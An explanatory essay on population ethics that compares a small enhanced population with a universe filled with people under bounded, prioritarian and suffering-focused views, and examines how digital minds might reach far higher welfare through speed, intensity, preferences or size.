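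The result also depends on how we combine good and bad. Forethought considers a view that bounds the value of each separately and then subtracts the bad from the good. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper bound, and that the lower bound is equally far from zero. A civilization that uses all 10²² stars in the affectable universe, but devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, gets almost to the upper bound on the good side. The bad things take up one star system's worth of resources, which is enough to get halfway to the lower bound, so they cancel about half the value of the good. This leaves the civilization well short of a near-best future, which Forethought defines as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one.

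This can make CORE better than FILLED. Suppose K is a trillion, good lives have welfare 10 and bad lives −10, and we apply the formula separately to the good lives and the bad lives. CORE is worth 9.1 if it has no bad lives. FILLED is worth almost 10 if it has none, but falls below CORE if it has more than about 10¹¹ bad lives, or one in every 10¹⁹. At that rate, CORE would probably have no bad lives. If suffering has no lower bound, even fewer bad lives in FILLED could make CORE better.

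If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound, FILLED stays close to the maximum even when a tenth of its lives are bad. Forethought finds this approach implausible for another reason. If a universe held a million galaxies of suffering and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it, its value would be zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise that value to half of the maximum, although the balance of good and bad would hardly have changed.

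### Diminishing returns for groups

Group prioritarianism (2024) applies diminishing returns to the welfare of each group. It is a response to the possibility of super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. Most theories favour replacing humans with such beings. Group prioritarianism takes the total welfare of each group, puts it through a function g that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results:

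V = g(welfare of humans) + g(welfare of super-beneficiaries)

If super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans and g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. If g is the logarithm, the best division gives each group half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

Even the smaller share, one thousandth of FILLED's resources, would support 10²⁷ human lives, a hundred trillion times as many as CORE contains. Group prioritarianism therefore gives a reason to keep some humans in a universe of happier beings, but no reason to limit their number to a million.

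Neither the square root nor the logarithm has a ceiling, but both narrow the gap between our two futures. If humans are the only group, CORE's value is the square root of 10¹⁴ and FILLED's is the square root of 10³¹, so CORE has about three billionths of FILLED's value instead of 10⁻¹⁷ of it. With logarithms it has 14/31, or 45 per cent, but this figure changes if we measure welfare in different units.

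The theory also needs to define what counts as a group. With square roots, one group with total welfare 1,000 contributes about 32, but two groups with 500 each together contribute about 45. Dividing people into new groups would then seem to improve the world without benefiting anyone. To prevent this, the theory treats populations with different groups as incomparable, so a world of humans alone is neither better nor worse than one that also contains super-beneficiaries, however happy they are.

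## Suffering-focused views, on which a smaller population risks less

So far we have assumed that everyone in CORE and FILLED has a good life, which is unlikely in populations this large. Suppose instead that one life in a million is dominated by suffering, with welfare −100, and the rest stay at 10. CORE then contains 10⁷ miserable lives and FILLED contains 10²⁴. On the total view, these lives reduce the value of each future by only about one part in 100,000.

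Suffering-focused views treat those lives as the most important fact about both futures. Their main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort, as Knutsson and Vinding (2024) explain in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*. The *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* says that the priority they give to suffering is a moral claim and does not depend on the balance of suffering and happiness in most people's lives. So someone can hold such a view even about a future in which 999,999 people in every million are happy.

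### Giving suffering extra weight

The mildest version still adds up welfare, but multiplies the bad part by a weight w greater than 1:

V = G − w × B

G is the combined welfare of the good lives, and B is the combined negative welfare of the bad ones, written as a positive number. In the worked case, every million lives add about 10⁷ to G and 100 to B, so good and bad balance when the weight w is about 100,000. Below that weight, each extra million lives improves the outcome, so FILLED is best, CORE second and a future without conscious beings last. Above it, each extra million makes the outcome worse, so the order reverses.

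If both futures have the same proportion of miserable lives, CORE never comes first, because any weight that makes it better than FILLED also makes an empty future better than CORE. A defender of a small core therefore has to expect less suffering per life in it. That may be reasonable, since a million people served by the machines of a whole supercluster could get far more care than 10²³ people who had to share them. If CORE had no miserable lives and FILLED still had one in a million, a weight above 100,000 would put CORE first, the empty future second and FILLED last. At a weight of a million, CORE could contain up to a million miserable lives, or one in ten million, before it became worse than an empty future.

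The switching point is very sensitive to the details. It falls to about 100 if one life in a thousand is miserable. It falls much further if we give extra weight to suffering wherever it occurs, instead of only in lives that are bad overall. A life at 10 might contain 15 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If suffering has weight w, that life is worth 15 − 5w, which is zero when w is 3. So someone who thinks suffering matters four times as much as happiness might strongly prefer FILLED or strongly prefer an empty future, depending on whether they apply that weight to all suffering or only to lives that are bad overall. Few people have considered that choice.

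### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Other versions set a threshold. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) defines a view on which some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the outcome worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are. If a life at −100 is below the threshold, an empty future is best, CORE is second and FILLED is last. If the threshold is at −1,000 and the view otherwise adds up welfare, FILLED is best.

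In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) supports such a priority partly with the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. People in extreme agony may find it so unbearable that nothing could make up for it, and Vinding thinks we should side with them. A critic can ask why their judgement during the agony should count for more than that of people who have recovered and are glad to be alive.

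Supporters also appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. Mogensen doubts that this supports a threshold, because leaving does nothing for the child and the citizens seem to be refusing to take part in a wrong. Mogensen then imagines the child in a distant country, where the suffering no longer produces the city's happiness but a rescue would still destroy it. In this case, Mogensen no longer finds it intuitive that the child's suffering must take priority.

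The paper's main argument starts from two other premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living.
- However many good lives we add, and however good they are, enough lives that are slightly not worth living would outweigh them.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. By separability, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k slightly bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts the first premise. A single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The second premise says that some number of slightly bad lives outweighs all the good lives in FILLED, so one tortured life outweighs those good lives too.

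Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion and looks for ways to avoid it. A total utilitarian can reject the first premise, since ten billion lives at −100 add up to −10¹², and more than 10¹⁴ lives at −0.01 would be worse. Someone else might reject the second premise and say that the best lives can justify any number of slightly bad ones.

The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations. Without that assumption we get a weaker view, on which it takes a certain number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, to outweigh every possible good. CORE has only ten million, but a thousand copies of it would have ten billion, which would make them worse than an empty future. If one CORE were better than an empty future, separability would make each further copy an improvement, so the thousand copies would be better too. CORE must therefore be either worse than an empty future or incomparable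 with it.

A small population helps much more if tortured lives are extremely rare. Mogensen notes that we could set the threshold at a level so dreadful that we might doubt anyone will ever reach it. Suppose each life has a one in 10²⁰ chance of reaching it. CORE then has about a one-in-ten-million chance of containing such a life, while FILLED should contain about ten billion.

### Counting only the bad

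Pure negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight. In the version Knutsson (2017) discusses, an act is right if no available alternative leads to a smaller sum of negative well-being. The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". CORE contains less suffering than FILLED, and an empty future contains none, so the empty future is best, CORE is second and FILLED is worst.

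On this view, CORE's good lives may be a bigger problem than its miserable ones. If each good life contains 5 units of suffering, together they contain 5 × 10¹³ units, about 50,000 times the 10⁹ units in the miserable lives. Curing everyone's ordinary troubles would then achieve far more than rescuing the ten million people whose lives are miserable. Many people who give priority to severe suffering would find that unacceptable, which is a reason to prefer a threshold.

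Teo Ajantaival calls a view minimalist if it defines "better" only as less of something bad. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) says that suffering has a victim, while the absence of happiness troubles nobody if nobody exists to miss it. In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) adds that the usual alternative, on which enough good can offset any bad, has ugly implications, such as that a life of unbearable agony with enough pleasure elsewhere in it would be better for the person than a completely untroubled life. Offsetting one person's agony with other people's pleasure is worse still. On the total view, adding ten million people at −100 to CORE would be an improvement if that made everyone else happier by slightly more than 0.0001.

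Knutsson (2024) states outright that the best possible population size is zero. He supports this by quoting Christoph Fehige, who compares a person to a barrel of water. Someone whose preferences are all satisfied is a full barrel, and each frustrated preference takes out a glass. A barrel can't be more than full, so creating a satisfied person gains nothing. Knutsson also praises Clark Wolf's ranking, which compares outcomes by the misery in them and allows other principles to break ties. If neither CORE nor FILLED contained any misery, they would tie, and another principle could still rank FILLED higher.

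The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* lists philosophers who have taken such views seriously, including Wolf and J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian". The list is a response to some opponents' claim that philosophers dismiss these views.

David Benatar reaches a similar ranking from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain, which he set out in 1997 and developed in the book *Better Never to Have Been*. He holds that the presence of pain is bad and the presence of pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On this view, existing has a disadvantage for a person in CORE, the pain, and no advantage over never existing, because someone who never existed would not be deprived of the pleasure.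 Any life with some pain in it therefore harms the person who lives it, even a life at 10. CORE would contain up to 10¹³ such harms and FILLED up to 10³⁰.

Benatar argues that the asymmetry explains why we feel sad about people who suffer on a distant island but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty one. Critics usually object that he treats absent pleasure and absent pain differently. If absent pleasure is merely "not bad" when nobody exists, absent pain could be "not good", and whether existing is better than never existing would depend on how much pleasure and pain a life contains.

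*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) offers a theory of experience inspired by Buddhism and Epicurus. An experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, meaning a felt need for the experience to change. Contentment is then as good as ecstasy, and Gloor extends the theory so that unconsciousness is as good as either. In one example, you are half asleep in a warm bed. You could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, but you would first have to walk through the cold for a minute, and you would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people will agree, though some will think you would be passing up something good.

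The table shows how each version ranks the futures, assuming that the threshold lies above −100 and that the threshold and weighted views otherwise add up welfare. "Empty" means no conscious beings from now on. Benatar's claim is about harm to individuals, so its row assumes that we compare outcomes by the number of people harmed.

| View | One life in a million is miserable | Nobody suffers at all |
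|---|---|---|
| Extra weight below 100,000 | FILLED, CORE, empty | FILLED, CORE, empty |
| Extra weight above 100,000 | Empty, CORE, FILLED | FILLED, CORE, empty |
| Threshold | Empty, CORE, FILLED | FILLED, CORE, empty |
| Pure negative utilitarianism | Empty, CORE, FILLED | All equal |
| Benatar's asymmetry | Empty, CORE, FILLED | All equal |
| Tranquilism, counting only experience | Empty, CORE, FILLED | All equal |

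### What could justify having a core

On the views in the last three rows, a populated future is never better than an empty one, so people who hold them need some other reason to want a core. If nobody in the core suffers, they have no objection to it, but they still consider it only as good as an empty future.

A core might instead be justified by what it does for others. Ajantaival argues that, on minimalist views, lives can be well worth living because of the problems they prevent elsewhere, but a population sealed off from everyone else could never have positive value, whatever happened inside it. So a core would have positive value only if it prevented more suffering than it contained.

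CORE contains about 5 × 10¹³ units of suffering, including those in its good lives. The core would meet the condition if it spared each of the 10¹⁹ or so wild mammals that may live on Earth during its billion years an average of five millionths of a unit. It would also meet the condition, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of someone else building FILLED by one in a trillion, since FILLED's miserable lives alone contain 10²⁶ units.

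However, the prevention has to depend on the core. In this scenario, unconscious machines already do all the work, and they could presumably look after wild animals just as well without it. The core matters only if the machines would do less in its absence, perhaps because conscious people keep the machines' goals on course, or because beings who have felt pain understand better what needs preventing. Otherwise, the core adds its own suffering and prevents none. Even then, a pure negative utilitarian might accept a core as part of a compromise with people who want one, if the alternative were a conflict that caused more suffering.

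It is also hard to tell whether conscious beings would reduce suffering overall. Knutsson (2017) lists considerations on both sides. If humans disappeared, more wild animals might suffer, sentient life could evolve again, and other civilizations might spread through space and do worse than we would. But humans might spread suffering far beyond Earth. A small core that stayed on Earth would avoid that danger, but it might have less reason to help anyone elsewhere.

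Another possible justification is that ending lives that have already begun would be wrong. Benatar distinguishes between lives worth starting and lives worth continuing, and holds that death is usually bad for the person who dies. Gloor says that tranquilism covers only the value of experiences, so the goals of people who already exist can override the reason it gives to prefer an empty world. These arguments could justify keeping the million people at a given time alive, but they don't require a next generation, and CORE consists of ten million generations. They would support a lasting core only if the same people stayed alive throughout.

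### Minds with a greater capacity for pain

The advantage of a small population depends on how much each member can suffer. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin suggest that digital minds might have deeper or more intense good and bad experiences than any animal, and could live through many lifetimes in a few hours. If a mind ran a million times faster than ours and a fault left it in agony for one hour, that hour would feel like more than a century.

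Suppose enhancement gives each of the core's members a welfare of 10¹⁸, enough to match FILLED on the total view, and raises their capacity for pain in the same proportion, so that a miserable life falls from −100 to −10¹⁹. Ten million such lives contain 10²⁶ units of suffering, as much as the 10²⁴ miserable lives in FILLED. If we add up suffering, the enhanced core is no safer than a universe full of ordinary people. On a threshold view it may be more dangerous, because its members could suffer more than any human can, and we could no longer set the threshold at a welfare level so low that we doubted anyone would fall below it.

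But the two capacities might not have to grow together. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with "gradients of bliss". Pain is useful because it alerts us to problems and makes us act. Pearce suggests that a drop from great happiness to lesser happiness could do the same, because the difference between better and worse states guides behaviour. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel less happy and pull their hand away.

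Nobody knows whether this would work for every kind of harm. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so the drop would have to be as hard to ignore as pain. Gloor mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. This suggests that the sensation can occur without the badness, but it does not show that a mind can lose the badness and still protect itself.

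Even if gradients of bliss did work, they might still involve suffering on the tranquilist view. A drop in happiness would count as suffering if it produced a craving to get back to the higher state. If it produced no craving, the members would be as well off as they could be, but no better off than if they were merely content. A pure negative utilitarian would have no objection to such a core, but would consider it no better than an empty future and so have no reason to create it. Gradients of bliss would matter most on the weighted and threshold views, under which the members' happiness could then count in full.

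### The world-destruction objection

If an empty future is best, it seems that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so. Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance. R. N. Smart made the argument in English in 1958, against negative utilitarianism, and it has been the standard objection since. Knutsson also describes a harsher case, in which the world has become a paradise with only some mild, brief suffering still to come. Pure negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it, and by the same reasoning it would be right to kill everyone in CORE to prevent one headache.

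Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which many critics prefer, faces similar cases. It implies that we should kill everyone if the future will otherwise contain more suffering than happiness, or if we can replace everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, with beings who will have slightly more well-being in total. The core may face the second case in practice. Machines that could fill the supercluster with happy digital minds might only need to kill a million people first, and on the total view, they should do so if there were no other way.

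Knutsson finds the replacement cases worse, because we are generally more willing to accept killing to prevent something terrible than to create something good. We kill injured animals to end their suffering, and police officers shoot people who are about to kill others. This is a fair point about motives, but most of those killings either help the one who dies or stop an attacker, and killing a million contented beings to spare some of them, or their descendants, a headache does neither.

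Defenders of both theories can say that such killings would almost never be the best option in practice. Anyone who attempted one would probably fail, provoke conflict and make things worse, and people with different values do better by cooperating. Knutsson accepts these practical points but denies that good habits are a full answer, because a utilitarian who has learned never to kill still has a theory on which killing everyone could be right.

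The reply succeeds against a critic whose only moral rule is to maximise total welfare. It is much weaker against someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed, but a suffering-focused view can include such a right too. Mogensen points out that the threshold view leaves room for one because it only ranks outcomes. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises the theory of value, replacing suffering with the frustration of needs to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

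None of these changes removes the part of the objection that isn't about killing. Suppose the core's members all freely choose to have no children, and die peacefully in old age. The strict views rank this future above one in which their descendants have almost perfect lives. Many people will reject that ranking, whatever they think about rights.

### Are the goods of life missing?

The remaining complaint is that the strict views leave out most of what people care about. Pure negative utilitarianism gives us no reason to make a million contented people happier, even if we would give up nothing by doing it. Among other replies, Knutsson says that in real life we always give something up, because we could have used the effort to prevent severe suffering. He adds that if happier people tend to suffer less, we would have a reason to make them happier anyway. Neither reply applies well to a civilization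 whose machines can do almost anything for a core that has already stopped suffering.

Knutsson's more radical reply is that positive well-being doesn't exist. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. Many people report the opposite about their own lives. Knutsson says he doesn't need to assume they are mistaken, because the disagreement may be about how to classify an experience. He admits he is unsure what more anyone could say. Critics can therefore classify their best experiences as good and reject the theory.

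Gloor takes life's happiest moments more seriously, such as holding a newborn child or reuniting with a lost love. He suggests that they matter to us largely because of our goals and life stories, and that they would lose much of their appeal if someone had faked them with false memories. If so, tranquilism could be right about experience while a wider theory found value in achievements and relationships.

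The strict views also have trouble with the length of life. Gustaf Arrhenius objects that, on Fehige's theory, a year in which every preference is satisfied is just as good as a century in which every preference is satisfied, and better than a century with a single disappointment. The members of CORE would therefore lose nothing by living one year instead of a hundred, as long as the shorter lives left no wish unfulfilled. Ajantaival answers that a longer life can do far more good for other people. But if machines already look after everyone in the core, its members may have very little left to do for one another.

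## How much welfare a single enhanced mind could have

On the total view, CORE's ten trillion lives can match FILLED's 10³⁰ only if each contains 10¹⁷ times as much welfare, or 10¹⁸ instead of 10. If each of those ten trillion lives were a million times as good as an ordinary good life, CORE would still have only a hundred-billionth of FILLED's value.

Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life even millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, and much easier to imagine an enormous number of people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reply that digital minds could far exceed us in several ways, and numbers are only one of them. They list nine routes to becoming a super-beneficiary. Two of them, easy copying and a low cost of living, mainly allow more minds to exist. The other seven could raise the welfare of a single mind.

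| Route | Theory of welfare it needs | Open to enhanced humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thought | Any on which more felt time means more welfare | Yes, if they are uploaded to computers |
| More time in good states | Any that counts pleasure | Yes, but probably at a higher cost than for new minds |
| More intense pleasure | Any that counts pleasure | Partly, since human brains may set a limit |
| Preferences that are easy to satisfy | Preference theories | Yes, if they change what they want |
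| Stronger preferences | Preference theories that can compare strength between minds | Unclear |
| More knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue | Objective list theories | Partly |
| A larger mind | Any, if welfare grows with size | Only by expanding an uploaded mind |

The last column is partly conjecture. Shulman and Bostrom say only that enhanced or uploaded humans could have some of these goods, at least in part. Changing an existing brain might take surgery or elaborate drug treatment, and a radical change might replace the original person with someone else. Designing a new mind avoids both problems, but a core of such minds might have little in common with us.

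### Running faster

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. At a million times our speed, someone who lived for 100 calendar years would experience 100 million years. If each of those years were as good as an ordinary one, the person's welfare would rise from 10 to 10⁷, leaving a factor of 10¹¹ still to be accounted for.

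This assumes that the last of those years adds as much welfare as the first. Forethought points out that, on the total view, a small population of very long-lived beings would lose most of the available value if each extra year of life added less welfare than the one before. For example, if lifetime welfare rose with the square root of felt time, a millionfold speed-up would multiply it by only 1,000, and the remaining factor of 10¹⁴ would have to come from elsewhere.

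Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware, up to speeds well above ours. A mind running a million times faster would then use about as much computing power as a million ordinary minds and have about as much experience as all of them together. Speed can therefore concentrate welfare in fewer minds, but it does not produce more welfare per unit of hardware.

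### Whether felt time is what counts

Speed raises welfare only if we measure an experience by how long it feels. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that no known theory of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration matters in itself. Beliefs about how long an experience lasted clearly don't change its value. If you are in pain for six minutes but always believe it was five, the mistake doesn't make you better off.

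One theory explains felt duration by the speed of our thoughts relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On this theory, time seemed to slow down because the student's thoughts had sped up. Mogensen finds this a plausible account of the feeling, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the person is thinking faster.

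On another theory, experience comes in frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. There is some evidence for frames. People who watch a spinning disk in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, and one experiment suggests that vision updates in windows of about 450 milliseconds. But a mind with continuous experience also seems possible, and it is unclear how to count its frames. If an unbroken stretch of experience counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

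The number of frames could matter if we were unconscious between them. Suppose each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Packing the frames more tightly could at most close the gaps, which would multiply the amount of pain or pleasure by 1 + y/x. If frames and gaps are equally long, the amount could at most double. A millionfold gain would be possible only if we are now conscious for a millionth of our waking lives, or about 0.06 seconds a day. Even then, as Mogensen points out, the gain would come from filling more clock time with experience.

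Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more convincing than any of these theories. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Each run contains the same experiences, so it seems each must be equally good for the person who lives it.

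Mogensen replies that the two runs feel alike at every point only if we match their moments by felt time, which assumes that felt time is what matters. If we instead count two experiences as alike whenever there is any way of matching their moments, then a constant pain that lasts one second is just like one that lasts two, although the longer pain is surely worse.

In *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, Pruss (2016) uses a similar case to support a different conclusion, that pleasure and pain come in separate units. Alice feels unchanging pleasure for an hour. Bob has the same hour of experience twice in a row. Chuck has Bob's stream of experience at double speed, so he also lives for one hour. If the same inner stream is always equally good, Chuck is as well off as Bob and presumably better off than Alice, although he and Alice both spend exactly one hour in the same pleasure. If pleasure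 comes in separate units, the puzzle disappears, because Chuck gets twice as many units as Alice.

Mogensen admits that a better theory might show that felt duration matters after all. Measuring by clock time also implies that we could make Simone's happy life better for her just by running the simulation more slowly, which seems to me at least as hard to accept as the view Mogensen rejects. But if clock time is the right measure, the whole factor of 10¹⁷ has to come from something other than speed.

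### More pleasure and stronger pleasure

Human pleasure has built-in limits. Appetite limits how much people can enjoy food, boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated pleasures, and only a few people can enjoy high status because it depends on outranking others. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could loosen these limits in digital minds and also remove much of the suffering.

However, spending more time in the best human states can increase welfare only by a limited amount. Suppose you now spend one hour in a thousand, or about nine hours a year, at the top of the human range, and the rest of your life is at least neutral on balance. If you stayed at the top all the time, your welfare would rise by a factor of at most 1,000, even if pleasure were all that mattered.

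Larger gains require more intense pleasure. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. If five seconds were worth ten years, each second would be worth more than 60 million ordinary ones. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade, but thinks that other kinds of mind might support experiences far beyond theirs.

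### What people report about their strongest experiences

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) tried to measure how widely the intensity of pleasure and pain varies. They hypothesize that the strongest human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest and common enough to matter, whereas scales from 0 to 10 seem to allow a ratio of only about ten.

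They ran their survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After discarding 13 responses that looked automated or unserious, they had 97 respondents aged 21 to 64. Each described their most intense pleasures and pains, scored them from 0 to 10, and then estimated how many times more intense the strongest was than the second strongest.

The median answer was 2, for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 people who gave clear answers about pleasure, the middle half of the ratios ran from 1.5 to 3.5, and the highest was 99. Six or seven successive doublings would produce a hundredfold range. The responses fitted simulations with a heavy-tailed distribution of intensities better than those with a normal one. More than 85 per cent of respondents described a larger ratio than their own scores implied, which suggests that people compress their most extreme experiences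 into the top of the scale.

This is weak evidence for a very wide range. The survey measured the gap between people's two most intense remembered experiences, and the gaps between less intense ones may be much smaller. Some respondents gave ratios below 1 or scored their second most intense experience above their first, so they may have found the task confusing. Others may have exaggerated. Forethought cites these results as preliminary evidence that the best experiences are far better than most, which is about as much as they can support. Even a hundredfold range in human experience would contribute little to a factor of 10¹⁷.

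It is also unclear what "a hundred times as intense" means. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine increasing someone's pain or pleasure by tiny amounts and counting one step each time the person notices a difference. But they allow that we may notice only percentage changes, as we roughly do with loudness. If each step were a 10 per cent increase, 48 steps would make an experience about 100 times as intense, and about 411 steps would make it 10¹⁷ times as intense. The second experience would be about nine times as good as the first if we measure welfare by the number of steps, but 10¹⁵ times as good if we measure it by intensity.

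### The evolutionary argument

There was no selection pressure for humans to feel the greatest possible pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom note that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single meal or sexual encounter improves them comparatively little. If stronger feelings motivate more effort, evolution should therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains.

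Economists have modelled other limits. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring device for ranking actions. The best device constantly updates its reference point, so happiness keeps returning to its long-term average. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggest that happiness might be bounded because of physical limits or because extreme emotions harm the body. *Evolution of utilities* (2011) likewise assumes upper and lower limits on hedonic utilities. These models help explain why an animal might have a narrow range of feeling, but they assume the limits rather than measure them.

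In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) expects the greatest pleasure that a given amount of energy could produce to equal the greatest pain. A reader of the post objected that severe pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that this reflects how evolution wired animals, and that artificial minds need not be wired the same way. Knutsson adds that even if Shulman is right about energy, hardware for pain might still be cheaper or easier to build. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses an Epicurean view that, like tranquilism, rules out any pleasure beyond perfect contentment.

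Setting those doubts aside, suppose the worst torment is 100 times as intense as the greatest human pleasure. Pleasures as intense as that torment would multiply welfare by 100. Combined with a millionfold speed-up and the full factor of 1,000 from staying at the top of the range, they would multiply it by 10¹¹. The remaining factor of a million would require bliss more intense than any human experience, or a larger mind.

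### Preferences and objective goods

On a preference theory, the simplest way to improve a mind's life is to give it preferences that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. We could also design one that wants at least one star, at least two, and so on up to ten trillion. The Virgo Supercluster would satisfy all ten trillion preferences, but few people would call this the best life ever lived. Some theories exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds could have ordinary preferences for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

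Making preferences stronger is less straightforward. If we multiply all of someone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities by 10¹⁷, their choices stay the same. So we cannot tell from choices alone that one mind's desires are 10¹⁷ times as strong as another's.

We could give everyone an equal say by setting each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and best at 1. No life could then contribute more than 1, so a core of 10¹³ lives could never match 10³⁰ fully satisfied ones. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that they ignore the emotional side of desire. Weighting people by their bargaining power would avoid treating the thermostat as an equal, but they think it comes close to "might makes right".

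Objective list theories allow some goods to grow more than others. A digital mind could begin life with perfect moral motivation and never do wrong, but it might then have no room to improve morally. Friendship is also limited in CORE, where each member can have at most 999,999 living friends within the group.

Achievement is more promising. On one account that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, the best achievements are difficult goals reached through plans that contain many levels of smaller plans. A mind that never got tired or distracted could pursue far more elaborate plans than we can. But the account leaves open whether a plan with 10¹⁷ times as many parts is 10¹⁷ times as valuable, and many people will think it is not.

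### The size of the mind

The last route is to build a bigger mind. Let a human-sized mind use one unit of resources and have one unit of welfare, and suppose a mind using s units has welfare sᵃ. The exponent a determines how quickly welfare grows with resources. If a is 1, doubling the resources doubles the welfare. If a is 0.5, doubling the welfare takes four times the resources.

With R units of resources in all, we can build R ÷ s minds of size s. Their total welfare is:

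(R ÷ s) × sᵃ = R × sᵃ⁻¹

Total welfare is higher with smaller minds if a is below 1 and with larger minds if a is above 1. The first example in the table compares one giant mind with the 10¹² human-sized minds that the same resources could support. The second divides all of FILLED's resources among a million minds, each 10¹⁷ times the size of a human one.

| Exponent a | One giant mind compared with 10¹² human-sized ones | A million giant minds compared with FILLED |
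|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 250 | 2,500 |

A small change in a therefore makes a large difference. When a is 0.9, welfare grows almost as fast as size, but the core still loses 98 per cent of FILLED's value.

Shulman and Bostrom do not estimate *a*. They point out that if welfare grows more slowly than cost, the best use of resources may be vast numbers of tiny minds, and that insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humans. If welfare grows faster than cost, a few very large minds would be best. It would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly our size were the most efficient. Even if they were, our brains contain parts that seem to add little. Much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

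Two of Shulman and Bostrom's footnotes point in opposite directions on the value of enlarging a mind. In one, they note that many theories of consciousness seem to allow extremely simple systems to be conscious. If a tiny mind can feel something, building many of them may take fewer resources than enlarging one. In the other, they consider the idea that pleasure reaches its maximum when it takes up a mind's whole attention. They answer that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of equally intense pleasure.

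### Evidence from animals and AI

Comparing animals might show how welfare capacity changes with brain size. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's has about one million. Suppose welfare range is proportional to neuron count raised to the power a. If a bee's welfare range is a hundredth of ours, a is about 0.4 between bees and humans, and if it is one 86,000th, a is 1. Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth for mice, whose brains have about 70 million neurons. This implies an exponent of about 0.55, although Kagan's weights concern moral status and not only welfare.

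Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, leaves open whether a bee's feelings span only a fraction of the human range, whether neuron counts are good evidence about this, and whether the range is the right thing to measure. It also leaves open whether methods for comparing animals would work for minds that run on computers. Even if we knew *a* precisely for brains between the size of a bee's and a human's, that would tell us little about a mind 10¹⁷ times larger than ours.

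There is somewhat better evidence that animals differ in how fast they perceive. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second. Mogensen gives figures of 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* gives a chance of about 70 per cent that species differ in how they experience time in ways that matter morally. But even the fastest of these insects perceives flicker only about six times as fast as we do, and perceiving faster flicker may not make an animal's pleasures count for more.

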